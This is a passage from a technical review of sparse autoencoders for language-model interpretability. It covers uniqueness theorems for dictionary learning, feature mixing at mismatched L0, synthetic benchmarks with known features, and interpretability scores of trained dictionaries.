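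The proof relies on a latent that mixes two features being nonzero more often than a latent that represents only one. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, a mixture is nonzero on about 2%, so the unmixed latents are the sparsest available. If the features occur only together, the mixture is also nonzero on 1%, and separating them no longer reduces the number of nonzero activations or the L1 penalty.

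A unique dictionary can still be hard to find. Spielman and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that works in $n$ dimensions for up to roughly $\sqrt{n}$ active latents per input, or about 23 when $n = 512$, ignoring constants. They also prove that algorithms of this kind fail a little above that level.

Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove the main uniqueness result for dictionaries wider than the data, the case that matters for SAEs, in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They assume that the true codes have at most $k$ active entries, that no two such codes give the same vector, and that the data contain enough varied examples. Any dictionary of the same width that reconstructs the data exactly with at most $k$ active entries per example then matches the true one, up to order and scale.

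The number of samples needed to guarantee a unique code can be very large. Spielman and colleagues describe an earlier guarantee that requires $k + 1$ samples for every possible set of $k$ latents. For sets of 20 out of 4,096 latents, that is more than $10^{55}$ samples, whereas Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion. Fewer may well suffice, but no data set can include more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

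The guarantee also depends on choosing the right $k$ and width. With $k = 1$ and 100 latents, the combination code for colours and shapes reconstructs everything exactly and is unique. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, for correlated features, an L0 below the true number of active features can also cause mixing.

### Why disentanglement is impossible in general

A well-known negative result about disentanglement seems to contradict these theorems. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that, without assumptions about the model or the data, no unsupervised method is guaranteed to find the true factors. The proof starts with independent factors that vary continuously. Reshaping each one to follow a normal distribution, rotating them all together, and then undoing the reshaping gives new factors that are also independent and have the same distributions, but each depends on all the originals.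 A suitably altered generator turns the new factors into exactly the same data, so no method can identify the true set from the data alone.

Dictionary learning assumes that the data are weighted sums of fixed directions, which rules out the reshaping that an arbitrary generator allows. The factors can still be rotated, and if they are always present and Gaussian, a rotation leaves their distribution unchanged, so even a linear model can't recover them. Sparse factors don't have this problem. If two factors occur one at a time, the data form a cross, and only axes along its arms give codes with a single active entry.

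Uniqueness therefore depends on the assumptions that Locatello and colleagues showed to be necessary. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about SAEs, whose built-in assumptions have to match the structure of the activations.

An L1 penalty may miss the factors even when the data determine them. Classical results on independent component analysis, which separates statistically independent sources, show that enough data determine the axes of two uniformly distributed factors that are always present. For these factors, however, the L1 penalty favours rotated axes over the true ones.

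### When two SAEs must agree

Nelson and colleagues ask only whether two SAE training runs on the same data will find nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. Agreement doesn't show that either dictionary contains the true features, since both runs could learn the combination code. But if the runs disagree, at least one has missed the true features.

They list three obstacles to applying the classical theorems:

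- **One-way latents.** A ReLU or TopK latent can't be negative, so SAEs often learn pairs of opposite directions. Such a pair has an absolute cosine near 1, which reduces the coherence guarantee to nothing.
- **Poorly conditioned dictionaries.** Uniqueness needs directions that don't overlap too much, and it is unclear whether SAEs learn such dictionaries.
- **Weak encoders.** The theorems concern the best codes for a dictionary, and a single-step encoder may not be able to compute them.

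Dorrell explains why L1 dictionaries can contain pairs of latents that point in opposite directions. If the data vary along a single line and the penalty is small, the best solution uses one latent when the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs. When the variable is above its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the best solution splits it into two opposite latents.

A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes either. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct every input equally well but activate different latents. Their construction puts four directions in one plane, for instance $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$. The vector $(1, 1)$ then has one code that uses the first two directions at 1 each and another that uses the last two at 0.75 each. An L1 penalty would favour the second code, whose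 values sum to 1.49 instead of 2, so the example applies less directly to L1 SAEs than to TopK SAEs.

The positive theorem by Nelson and colleagues requires conditions only on the combinations of latents that actually occur, rather than on every possible combination. For two random inputs, the directions of the latents active on either input must be close enough to perpendicular that a reconstruction from them has nearly the same length as its code. The combinations and values must also be varied enough, and reconstruction must be accurate on almost every input. Two SAEs that meet these conditions have nearly the same dictionary and codes, and the difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. While checking the proof with the proof assistant Lean, they found that their original assumption about varied values was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

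Reconstruction error is a problem for this theorem in practice. Ordinary TopK SAEs had a mean squared error of 0.166 on Pythia-160M activations scaled to length one. Wang and colleagues cite a related uniqueness result for TopK SAEs, by Song and colleagues, that requires the error to be exactly zero.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to remove the obstacles by allowing negative latents, penalising overlap between directions and giving the encoder five steps. On synthetic data, this raised the average cosine between matched directions in two runs from 0.61 to 0.999, though the synthetic codes contained negative values, which put the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage. On Pythia-160M, the same changes lowered the cosine from 0.81 to 0.80, even though reconstruction improved. The researchers suspect optimisation is the main remaining barrier. They tested only variants of TopK, so it is unknown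 whether L1 SAEs would behave the same way.

### Features that depend on each other

Many recovery theorems assume that features occur independently, but concepts in language often form hierarchies. For example, every text about labradors is also about dogs. Dorrell analyzes how such hierarchies affect an L1 dictionary, without assuming anything about how the data were generated. The analysis covers the best possible codes rather than those a ReLU encoder produces.

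For two latents whose directions have a cosine of $\cos\theta$, look only at inputs where the first latent is zero. If the second latent has a mean of $\bar a_2$ over all inputs and is sometimes zero, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

$$\min_{a_1 = 0} \frac{a_2 - \bar a_2}{\bar a_2} \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{a_1 = 0} \frac{a_2 - \bar a_2}{\bar a_2}.$$

If the two latents are rare and independent, $a_2$ ranges from zero to well above its mean while $a_1$ is off. The limits then run from −1 to beyond 1, so every angle is allowed. But if the first latent stands for dogs and the second for labradors, $a_2$ is always zero when $a_1$ is. Both limits are then −1, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1 and the two directions must be identical. An optimal L1 dictionary therefore can't contain separate latents for a concept and its subconcept if the subconcept's latent fires only when the concept's does.

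The dictionary can instead split dogs into separate breeds, or keep a general dog latent that stays off for labradors (absorption). Both make the latents mutually exclusive, which the condition allows. If the dictionary has no labrador latent, the optimum mixes some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, so the dog latent still isn't pure.

Dorrell checked the condition on an L1 SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, none of the 14 million pairs violated it on text like the training data. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it doesn't show that the latents are true features. The result does suggest that the objective shapes which concepts a trained dictionary can contain.

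Hierarchy also violates Nelson and colleagues' condition on varied combinations, which requires that for every latent, there can be two inputs that share only that latent. Two inputs about labradors would always share the dog latent as well as the labrador latent.

Choosing the dictionary's width is also a problem, because nobody knows how many features a language model has. A dictionary with more latents than there are features can lower its L1 norm by adding latents for combinations of features, as in the example of colours and shapes. Dorrell shows that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, the optimum can have a separate latent for every distinct direction in the data. Adding latents therefore doesn't bring an L1 dictionary steadily closer to the true features.

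Dorrell also describes a 2026 theorem by Cui and colleagues that does guarantee recovery by SAEs, provided the features are extremely sparse and no two of their directions have a positive cosine. At most 1,024 directions in 512 dimensions can meet the cosine condition, so the theorem doesn't cover a dictionary of 4,096.

### Concepts that are not single directions

All of these theorems assume that an activation is a sum of fixed directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that this assumption determines what it means to recover a concept. Hindupur and colleagues examine the region of activation space where each latent fires and show that the encoder adds further assumptions.

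A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can be monosemantic only if a flat boundary separates its concept from all the others. Suppose a model represents three concepts by strengths of 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction. A ReLU latent can fire at 3 alone, but no latent along this direction can fire at 2 alone, because one that fires at 2 also fires at 1 or 3. Hindupur and colleagues cite research that found features of this kind, which depend on the size of the activation as well as its direction.

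Because TopK latents compete, their regions can have more complicated shapes. TopK can separate some concepts that a flat boundary can't, provided they differ in angle. But its fixed number of active latents suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions, and concepts in language models seem to vary in this. Hindupur and colleagues point to evidence that truth can lie along one direction, while the days of the week form a circle in two dimensions. A ReLU SAE can use a different number of latents for each, but no single latent's direction can represent the whole circle.

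## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows which features a language model represents, so we can't check an SAE's dictionary against them. Researchers therefore also test SAEs on synthetic data with known features. They choose a set of feature directions and make each activation vector by adding together a few of them, each scaled by a random strength. They then train an SAE only on these vectors and compare its dictionary with the true directions.

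Synthetic data are built as sparse sums of fixed directions, as the uniqueness theorems assume. Language model activations may not meet that assumption, so a failure on synthetic data is more informative than a success.

A common way to score a dictionary is to take each of the $N$ true directions $f_i$, find the dictionary direction $d_j$ most similar to it, and average the cosines:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\, \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

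This mean max cosine similarity is 1 if every feature has an exact match. A random dictionary still scores above 0, because the best of many random directions is always somewhat close to a given feature. The best match has a cosine of about 0.19 with 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, and about 0.34 with 3,200 in 100 dimensions. Some studies instead count the features whose best match exceeds a cut-off such as 0.8 or 0.9. Others match features to latents one to one, so that two features can't share a latent. All these scores compare only directions, so a latent can score well and still fire on the wrong inputs.

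### An L1 SAE that recovers its features

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported the first such success for L1 training in 2022, in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from the AI safety company Conjecture. They drew 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions and switched on an average of five features per input. Some features were much more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained a ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty, 512 latents and dictionary directions of length one.

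The SAE recovered the features almost completely when the L1 coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Below that range too many latents were active, and above it too few. At low coefficients the SAE reconstructed its inputs well but recovered the features poorly, so one could not find the good range from reconstruction error alone. The success surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well without finding the true features.

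The recovery also goes beyond what the worst-case theorems guarantee. In 256 dimensions, 512 random directions have a coherence of about 0.28, and at that coherence the Donoho–Elad condition guarantees recovery only for codes with at most two active latents. The data had five on average, so the result supports the argument that typical codes are much easier to recover than the worst ones.

Recovery remained good with up to eight times as many latents as features, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. However, MMCS uses only the best-matching latent for each feature, so a dictionary with all 512 true directions and 3,000 latents for combinations of features would still score 1.

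Conjecture's researchers also looked for signs of a good L1 coefficient that they could check without knowing the true features. As they raised the coefficient, the reconstruction loss stayed roughly constant over a range and then jumped, and the dictionary recovered the true features well within that range. Dead latents appeared when the dictionary or the penalty was too large. On a small language model, these signs differed enough from those in the synthetic data that the researchers wanted further experiments before concluding that they had found the model's features.

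*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the synthetic result with public code, since the original code was proprietary, and lists further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

### Fewer active latents than active features

In an L1 SAE, the coefficient controls the number of active latents indirectly. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used BatchTopK SAEs to set this number directly and asked what happens when it doesn't match the number of features in the data.

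Their main test had 50 features with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions. The features were randomly correlated, and their frequencies ranged from 5% to 34.5% of inputs. Each input had 11 active features on average, a number they call the true L0. They trained SAEs with 50 latents at three levels of sparsity.

| L0 of the SAE | Activity rate | Learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | Every latent mixes several features |
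| 11 | 22% | Every latent matches one feature |
| 18 | 36% | Many latents match one feature, others mix several |

The SAE with the lowest activity rate separated the features worst. Its latents for common features were the most badly mixed.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true feature directions, limited it to an average of five active latents, and compared it with the trained SAE on 100,000 inputs. The mean squared error was 4.88 for the true dictionary and 2.73 for the trained one. Training minimises this error, so it leads to the wrong dictionary because of the objective, not because optimisation fails.

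This undermines the usual comparison of SAE designs by reconstruction error at equal L0, which favoured the newer designs over L1 SAEs. If that L0 is below the true one, the design with the lower error may just be better at mixing features. A method that found the true dictionary would then have a higher error, and researchers might discard it.

### Why correlated features mix

In a smaller example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, $f_0$, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly.

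They then lowered the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the true dictionary, so that failure to find it could not explain any errors. Training still moved the SAE away from it. The latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ each gained a component of $f_0$, but none of one another's features. This component was negative when the correlation was negative, and there was no mixing when the correlation was zero.

An SAE with too few active latents must leave out some of the features present in an input. Suppose it leaves out $f_0$ when the latent for $f_1$ fires. If the correlation of 0.4 is between the features' on-off values, $f_0$ is present on 64% of the inputs that contain $f_1$, compared with 40% of all inputs. Adding a little of $f_0$ to the latent for $f_1$ therefore improves the reconstruction on average. With a correlation of −0.4, $f_0$ is present on only 16% of the inputs that contain $f_1$, so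 subtracting a little of $f_0$ improves it.

In a language model's dictionary, this effect might give a latent for French poetry a negative amount of every concept that rarely appears near French poetry. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use Harry Potter as an example of such a concept.

They also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when the SAE sometimes has to leave out a feature. The theorem covers TopK SAEs with perpendicular features, no biases, and encoder templates equal to the dictionary directions. The proof tilts the latent for feature $i$ slightly towards feature $j$:

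$$d_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

Let the two features have strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$. If both are present but only latent $i$ fires, the error along their two directions changes from $m_j^2$ to

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}.$$

If feature $i$ is present without feature $j$, the error rises from zero to

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 m_i^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}.$$

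With both strengths at 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the tilt reduces the error by 0.20 on inputs where the SAE leaves out feature $j$, and adds 0.01 where feature $j$ is absent. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the reduction is 0.02 and the increase only 0.0001. The benefit shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but the cost shrinks with its square. (The cost also shrinks with the square if both latents fire.) However rarely the SAE leaves out feature $j$, a small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error. Writing $A$ for the event that latent $i$ fires while the SAE leaves out an active feature $j$, the slope of the average error at the true dictionary is

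$$-2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A],$$

which is negative whenever $A$ can happen.

In the theorem, the slope always favours a positive tilt because both strengths are positive, even for features that are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, but the tilt in the trained SAEs followed the sign of the correlation. The likely explanation is the decoder's offset $b_{\text{dec}}$, which the theorem leaves out. The offset can supply the average amount of whatever the code omits, so mixing helps only if the omitted feature is either more common or less common than usual when the latent fires.

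An L1 SAE should face similar pressure, although the theorem doesn't cover it. Soft thresholding also makes the SAE leave out part of every active feature, and mixing can recover some of what is missing.

It also matters whether training approaches the correct L0 from above or below. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs that started at different L0 values and ended at the true value of 11. One that started at 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 kept many incorrect latents, apparently because it had settled into a poor local minimum. A weak L1 penalty leaves too many latents active, so starting with one and gradually strengthening it approaches the correct L0 from above, which is safer.

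### Estimating the right L0

With a real language model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose a measure that needs only the dictionary, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of its $m$ directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

If several latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. Suppose the true features are perpendicular and latents $i$ and $j$ contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared feature. The cosine between their directions is then $\gamma_i \gamma_j$ instead of zero. In the test with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. Squeezing the 50 features into 40 dimensions made their directions overlap, but $c_{\text{dec}}$ was still lowest near the true L0.

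The measure also works on the example of ten colours and ten shapes, where L0, L1, overlap and reconstruction error all did not reveal the combination latents. The combination dictionary has a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of about 0.09, compared with 0 for the separate one. But the measure fails on the rotated axes, because the true and rotated axes are both perpendicular pairs and so both have a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of zero.

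Choosing L0 is harder when the dictionary is too narrow. With 25 latents for the 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The latents mixed features least at this L0, but they still contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own.

JumpReLU SAEs gave similar results on the 50 features. Their L0 also stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients, much like the plateau Conjecture's researchers had seen in the loss of their L1 SAEs.

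Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens for each. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a labelled concept from only a few latents. Over more than 100 probing tasks, accuracy on both models peaked at an L0 of around 200, just above where $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to rise sharply as L0 was lowered.

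An L0 of 200 is an activity rate of 0.61%. Making the code sparser than this made the latents worse at picking out concepts. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts trained SAEs, most SAEs with a known L0 had an L0 below 100, including SAEs for large models.

These results are weaker evidence than those from synthetic data, because a peak in probing accuracy doesn't establish that the latents match the model's true features. Llama's curve had a clear minimum, but the curve for layer 5 of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, and combining it with other tests when available.

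A single best L0 may not exist. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. The researchers suspect that the threshold was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, lost much less probing accuracy at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs.

### A much harder test

Setting the right L0 doesn't guarantee that an SAE will recover the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that earlier synthetic tests were too easy because they had at most about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They therefore drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active per input, and gave every SAE the correct width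 of 3,200 and the correct L0 of 20.

The experiments covered TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE trains the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest, which encourages that part to learn general features. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with a dictionary direction was above 0.8.

| Feature frequencies | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by the other three | Explained variance |
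|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 99.9% | Almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200) | About 67% for the other three |
| Very unequal | 43% | 7–9% | About 71% for all four |

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly every one and BatchTopK almost none, although the two designs differ only in whether they select latents per input or per batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each input allows fewer alternative solutions. *Sparse but Wrong* tested only BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and the gap also casts doubt on its assumption that its findings should apply to TopK because the designs are so similar.

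The unequal frequencies, which are more realistic, ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3% of inputs and were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four designs recovered mainly the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

The SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, but they could still represent a large part of each input with them, because common features account for most feature occurrences. With these frequencies, the most common 7% of features make up half of all occurrences, the most common 9% make up 59%, and the most common 43% make up almost 99%. The low recovery rate still matters to anyone who wants a complete list of features or cares about a rare one.

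That explanation doesn't apply to the equal-frequency result, where BatchTopK explained two thirds of the variance with a dictionary that was almost entirely wrong. A rough calculation shows why good reconstruction is weak evidence of a correct dictionary in this setting. Suppose we try to rebuild any vector from 3,200 random directions, each time adding the one closest to what remains. In 100 dimensions, the closest direction has a cosine of about 0.34 at the start, so the first step removes about 12% of the squared length. Even if each later step removed only 9% of what remained, 20 steps would remove about 85% without using any true features. An SAE's single-step encoder can't search like this, but the dictionary has enough directions to reconstruct data whose true features it doesn't contain.

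### How difficult the problems are

The synthetic tests disagree partly because they pose very different problems. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger test that falls between the extremes. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 features are active on each input. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, where a specific feature can be present only if a more general one is.

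One way to compare the tests is to give an encoder the true directions as its templates and look at its highest scores. If all active features have strength 1, absent features get their scores only from interference. The table shows the standard deviation of these scores and how many absent features would outscore active ones if the encoder kept only as many latents as there are active features.

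| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active features | Interference | Absent features among the top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.14 | about 0 of 5 |
| *Sparse but Wrong* | 50 | 100 | 11 | 0 | 0 of 11 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | about 4 of 34 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | about 13 of 20 |

The main test in *Sparse but Wrong* used data with fewer features than dimensions and no interference, so superposition can't have caused the mixing of features at low L0. This makes the negative finding strong. Exact recovery at the right L0 is weaker evidence, because the SAE never had to separate overlapping directions.

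Korznikov and colleagues' problem is so hard that a single-step encoder would produce mostly false activations even with the true dictionary. TopK's 99.9% recovery therefore doesn't mean that its latents fired on the right inputs. Training averages over a huge number of inputs, so a latent can learn the right direction even if it often fires by mistake.

The difficulty doesn't depend only on the ratio of features to dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* has 21 features per dimension, not far below the 32 in Korznikov and colleagues' data, but it has much less interference, because interference depends on the number of active features relative to the number of dimensions. The ratio $n/\log m$ from the guarantee for random sets of active latents gives a similar ranking. It is 41 for Conjecture's data, 79 for *SynthSAEBench* and 12 for Korznikov and colleagues' data, which is the only one of the three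 where the number of active features (20) exceeds the ratio.

It isn't clear which test is closest to a language model, because we don't know how many features a language model has or how many are active at once. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a feature's largest cosine with any other feature averages about 0.15 in its data, roughly what a billion random directions would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average is about 0.36. By that standard, the test by Korznikov and colleagues is much harder than finding features in a language model with thousands of dimensions, unless the model has far more features active at once than researchers usually assume.

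### Plain L1 on known features

Neither *Sparse but Wrong* nor the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues used a ReLU encoder trained with a plain L1 penalty, so their results don't directly apply to the original design. Other experiments from 2026 did.

Bal compared L1 and TopK SAEs on the toy network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. Each SAE had 128 latents, and a feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. The figures are averages over three training runs.

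| SAE in Bal's comparison | L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

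Here a lower activity rate went with better recovery. Each of the 22 features was present on 5% of inputs, so only about 1.1 were active on average, and every SAE in the table used more latents than that. The results fit *Sparse but Wrong*, where an L0 above the true one also causes mixing. They don't show what would happen to an L1 SAE with an L0 below the true one. Low reconstruction error was again misleading, since for both designs the SAE with the lowest error recovered the fewest features.

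In eight dimensions, a dictionary of 128 random directions would have an 11% chance of containing a match for any given feature at the 0.9 cut-off. The 15% of features recovered with the weakest L1 penalty and the 11% recovered by TopK with $k = 13$ are therefore close to what an untrained dictionary would recover.

Bal also found latents that matched a feature by absolute cosine but never fired for it. In a retrained TopK SAE with $k = 4$, this happened for two of the 22 features, both with an absolute cosine above 0.999. The toy network had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each such pair. That latent matched both features by absolute cosine, but the ReLU lets it fire for only one of them. An L1 SAE has the same ReLU and could fail in the same way.

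*SynthSAEBench* tests L1 training on a larger scale. Its SAEs had 4,096 latents and an average L0 between 15 and 45, and were trained on 200 million inputs. The researchers adjusted the L1 coefficient during training to reach the chosen L0. They compared the L1 SAEs with BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and with SAEs that choose latents one at a time by matching pursuit, a greedy search like the one in the rough calculation above.

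No design recovered all the features it had room for. The researchers used the F1 score to measure whether latents fired on the right inputs. This score combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Supervised linear classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear method could find the information in the activations. Matching pursuit reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers increased interference by reducing the number of dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery got worse.

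Part of the shortfall was inevitable, because the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, and narrow dictionaries tend to mix in features that have no latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width, reasoning that SAEs for language models are also narrower than the true set of features. The test therefore can't show how well an L1 SAE would do with enough latents.

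L1 SAEs did poorly on every measure when the hierarchies were deeper. But when feature strengths varied widely, their directions matched the true ones better than any other design's, and the researchers don't know why. Wide variation improved the directions for all designs, because strong activations reveal a feature's direction clearly. It also made the firing less accurate, because weak activations are hard to tell from interference.

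In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained another 35 SAEs on the same data, including L1 SAEs at seven levels of L0. When latents were matched one-to-one with true features, their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across all designs, well above chance but far from full recovery. As the L0 of the L1 SAEs fell from 45 to 15, an activity rate of 1.1% falling to 0.37%, the latents fired more accurately and the F1 score rose steadily. However, the match between latent and feature directions stayed level or worsened slightly.

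## Activity rates and interpretability scores in trained dictionaries

The true features of real language models are unknown, so researchers read the text that activates each latent and judge whether one description fits all of it. L1 SAEs did well on such tests in 2023 and 2024, and their latents fired rarely, so a low activity rate came to look like a sign of success. But the same experiments produced many latents that fired even more rarely and that nobody could interpret.

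### Scoring the latents of a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues drew most of their evidence from a dictionary of 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. One latent responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of all training tokens but 81% of those on which the latent fired. This share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its value was above 5. The latent missed some Arabic, such as the prefix meaning "the", where a different latent fired instead.

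They chose that latent because it was easy to check. To test typical latents, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. A polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic if you read only its strongest examples, so the team divided each unit's range of values into 11 equal intervals, and Jermyn scored examples from across the range. The maximum score was 14: up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well it fitted the activating tokens, 3 for how well it fitted the unit's effect on the model's output, and 3 for how specific it was. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

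Another test checked whether an explanation of a latent predicts which output tokens the latent makes more likely. Anthropic's language model Claude read the explanation and judged whether each of 100 tokens would plausibly come next. Half were tokens that the latent strongly promotes and half were random, so guessing would give 50%. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons. A latent can't do well on this test just by firing rarely, because half of the tokens are always ones it promotes. SAE training also doesn't use a latent's effect on the output, so the result is evidence about the language model and not only about its training text.

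Both tests compare latents with neurons, and the two differ in more than how often they fire. The tests also leave out the worst latents. Before scoring, Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 dead latents and 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million, together 11% of the dictionary.

A latent can also score well without separating factors. In one of the larger dictionaries trained by Bricken and colleagues, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. A latent for "the" in physics is easy to describe, but it combines two factors, as a latent for red triangles would. Representing the word and the subject separately would take two active latents instead of one, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the L1 penalty may be making the code too sparse here. They suspect, though, that the language model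 does represent some of these combinations, because a combined feature can predict physics nouns more sharply than separate features for "the" and physics, whose effects on the next token can only add up.

### Two clusters of firing frequencies

While developing their method, Bricken and colleagues often judged a dictionary by a histogram of its latents' firing frequencies on a logarithmic scale. For one dictionary, the histogram had a peak near one token in 100,000 and another near one in 10 million. Almost all the latents around the first peak were interpretable, and almost none around the second were. They describe this as anecdotal. They call the histogram a proxy for dictionary quality, and relied on it partly because their information-based measure had failed.

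So they looked for a large number of latents in the more frequent cluster. An activity rate can't measure this, and it can even improve when more latents fall in the less frequent cluster, because adding latents that almost never fire lowers the rate, much as adding dead latents does.

Bricken and colleagues think the rare cluster is an artifact of SAE training, not a property of the language model. Longer training killed more of the latents in this cluster, so many of them may already have been dying.

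Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the work on another one-layer model and reported the results in a comment published with the paper. A significant fraction of the latents were interpretable, but more than half belonged to a cluster that fired very rarely. The latents in this cluster had almost identical encoder templates but different dictionary directions, and 95% of them fired together on one input. The same template direction appeared when Nanda trained from a different random start, which suggests that it reflects something real about the model, but he could not work out what.

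Nanda's rare cluster included every latent that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would therefore be in the bad cluster in his dictionary but in the good one in Bricken and colleagues' histogram, so no single frequency separates good latents from bad ones. The two clusters often overlapped in the wide dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained with a strong L1 penalty. In a follow-up note, *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, Templeton, Batson and Henighan add that most latents in very wide dictionaries ended up in the rare cluster.

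### Larger language models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied L1 SAEs to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, using the same weights for the encoder templates and the dictionary directions. To score a latent automatically, they had GPT-4 read five text fragments that strongly activated it and write a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's values on five more strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true values.

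SAE latents scored far better on average than individual dimensions of the activation vector, random directions, principal components and independent components. This advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 the latents scored about the same as independent components, and in the last layer they scored hardly better than the alternatives. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

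Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether sparsity alone could explain the SAE's advantage in interpretability. A principal component is active on every input to one side of a plane through the origin, while an SAE latent is active only above a threshold. To make the other methods about as sparse as an SAE, they kept only the $K$ strongest principal or independent components on each input, with $K$ equal to the average L0 of an SAE. This closed only a small part of the gap, so the SAE's directions must account for much of it.

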